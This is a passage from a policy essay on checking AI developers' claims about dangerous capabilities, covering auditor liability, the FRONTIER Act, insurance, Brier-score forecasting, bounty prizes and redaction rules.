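An auditor can't easily check that the developer has shown it everything. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first reflects the best of current practice, and they recommend it for frontier AI generally. The second gives auditors more access to private information, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and they consider the third and fourth levels not yet feasible. They suggest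 paying whistleblowers who reveal omissions, since it is very difficult to prove that a company has hidden nothing.

An evaluator's liability must be large enough to discourage careless work but small enough that someone will take the job. Suppose an evaluator charges $500,000 and faces a 1% chance of a $100 million judgment. Its expected loss is $1 million, so it would refuse the work, probably for the riskiest models first. If the law capped its liability at ten times the fee, or $5 million, the expected loss would be $50,000.

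The FRONTIER Act would go much further in protecting licensed verifiers. Someone harmed in a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The main threat to a careless verifier would be losing its licence. The government would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had flagged the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Brundage and colleagues also favour some protection for auditors, but only if auditors follow best practice and the law still holds at least one of the auditor and developer liable. A sensible rule would make the developer liable for its claim and the evaluator liable, up to a cap, for carelessness in its own certificate.

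Weil mainly worries that developers would choose and pay their verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of securities shopped around for lenient credit-rating agencies, and AI developers could do the same with verifiers. Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that whoever judged the risk would lose money by underestimating it. But Weil accepts that premiums are unlikely to reflect extreme, improbable catastrophes, because no insurer could pay for them. Insurance could therefore do more to keep developers honest about ordinary hacking than about engineered pathogens. For claims about pathogens, Weil would make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them accountable for false ones.

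A pilot programme in Connecticut may provide some evidence. It allows up to five approved verifiers (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), and the governor has signed the law creating it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. Weil says certification would help a company in court without fully shielding it. However, the pilot covers compliance with state AI and privacy laws, so it may reveal little about tests for dangerous capabilities.

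### Stating a probability

A developer could state a probability instead of choosing between "does not" and "cannot rule out". For example, it could write, "We think there is a 10% chance that someone will demonstrate this capability within a year." A regulator could score such forecasts with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe.

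The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a developer believes the probability is 10% and says so, its expected score is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. If it states 0% or 20% instead, its expected score is 0.10.

A developer does best to report the risk it believes only if it cares only about its score. Suppose each point of Brier score costs it $10 million, and each percentage point it takes off the stated risk earns it trust worth $10,000. Its best choice is then to state a figure five percentage points below its true belief, so a developer that believed the risk was 4% would state zero.

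Scoring is also very slow for rare events. If a developer states a 1% risk when the true risk is 3%, there is a 54% chance that nobody refutes any of its first 20 claims. The developer would have to make 99 claims for a 95% chance of at least one refutation, which would take about ten years at ten claims a year. One refutation in 99 would still be weak evidence that the developer had understated the risk, because a developer with a true risk of 1% would have a 63% chance of at least one. Pooling forecasts from several companies would speed this up, but many of their claims could be refuted together using a single new elicitation method.

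Forecasts of test results could be scored sooner than forecasts of public demonstrations. STREAM already asks how much a model might improve within three to six months, and testers could check the answer by repeating the test. A developer that was regularly wrong about its models' next scores would deserve less trust when it forecasts rarer events. Forecasts of public demonstrations are also weaker because a developer can make a demonstration less likely by keeping skilled people away from the model.

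### Paying people to prove a developer wrong

AI companies already pay outsiders who get past their models' safeguards. A similar prize could go to anyone who demonstrates a capability the developer said its model lacks. Entrants would work at a secure site on a version of the model without safeguards, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous materials. An independent panel would judge the results. The developer would deposit the money in advance so it couldn't refuse to pay.

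If nobody won the prize, that would be some evidence that the model lacks the capability. Suppose a careful developer's tests have left a 2.4% chance that its model has the capability, and that entrants would find it half the time if it existed. A year without a winner would lower the chance to about 1.2%. For an untested model, the chance might fall from 20% to about 11%. These figures assume that skilled people try hard to win, which they would not do for a small prize or in a short contest.

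There is little direct evidence on prizes of this kind. Companies' terms of service may even discourage unpaid attempts, because researchers can fear losing their accounts or being sued. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbors for good-faith researchers who disclose their findings responsibly, and point out that developers could promise not to retaliate without waiting for legislation. *Liability rules and standards*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, also notes that safe harbors can protect independent researchers as well as AI companies.

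A prize could also pay people to invent dangerous methods. The organisers could vet entrants and keep the methods secret, but even the losers would still know the techniques they had learned. Prizes therefore suit tests of hacking on practice servers much better than tests of biology. They also work better for claims that a model can't complete a task than for claims about uplift, because refuting an uplift claim usually takes an expensive controlled trial.

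### Secrets and very narrow claims

All of these proposals require someone to see details that the public can't. The questions in a weapons test may be hazardous, and the most effective prompts may be trade secrets. Under STREAM, a developer can leave out sensitive details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, whose statement appears in the report. Readers still have to trust that party, but it has less reason than the developer to describe weak testing as strong.

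The FRONTIER Act would make redactions easier to challenge. A developer would have to describe and justify each one, keep the removed text for five years and send the government a complete copy. For verifiers' reports, a state attorney general who had opted in could ask the Department of Commerce to review a redaction that looked too broad, and the department would have 30 days to decide. The developer would no longer be the only judge of what to hide, though the public still would not see the missing evidence.

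Narrow claims are harder to deal with because they can be accurate and still uninformative. "One tester failed to complete this protocol in three attempts" could qualify for a safe harbor, receive a certificate and go unrefuted in any prize contest, while giving a reader almost no information about risk. Regulators could require developers to accompany each scoped claim with their overall judgement of the risk and their reasons for thinking the test supports that judgement. STREAM asks for both. The judgement would be an opinion, so a later discovery wouldn't by itself make it false. But a developer that had made only three attempts would find it hard to show a reasonable basis for saying that the risk was low.
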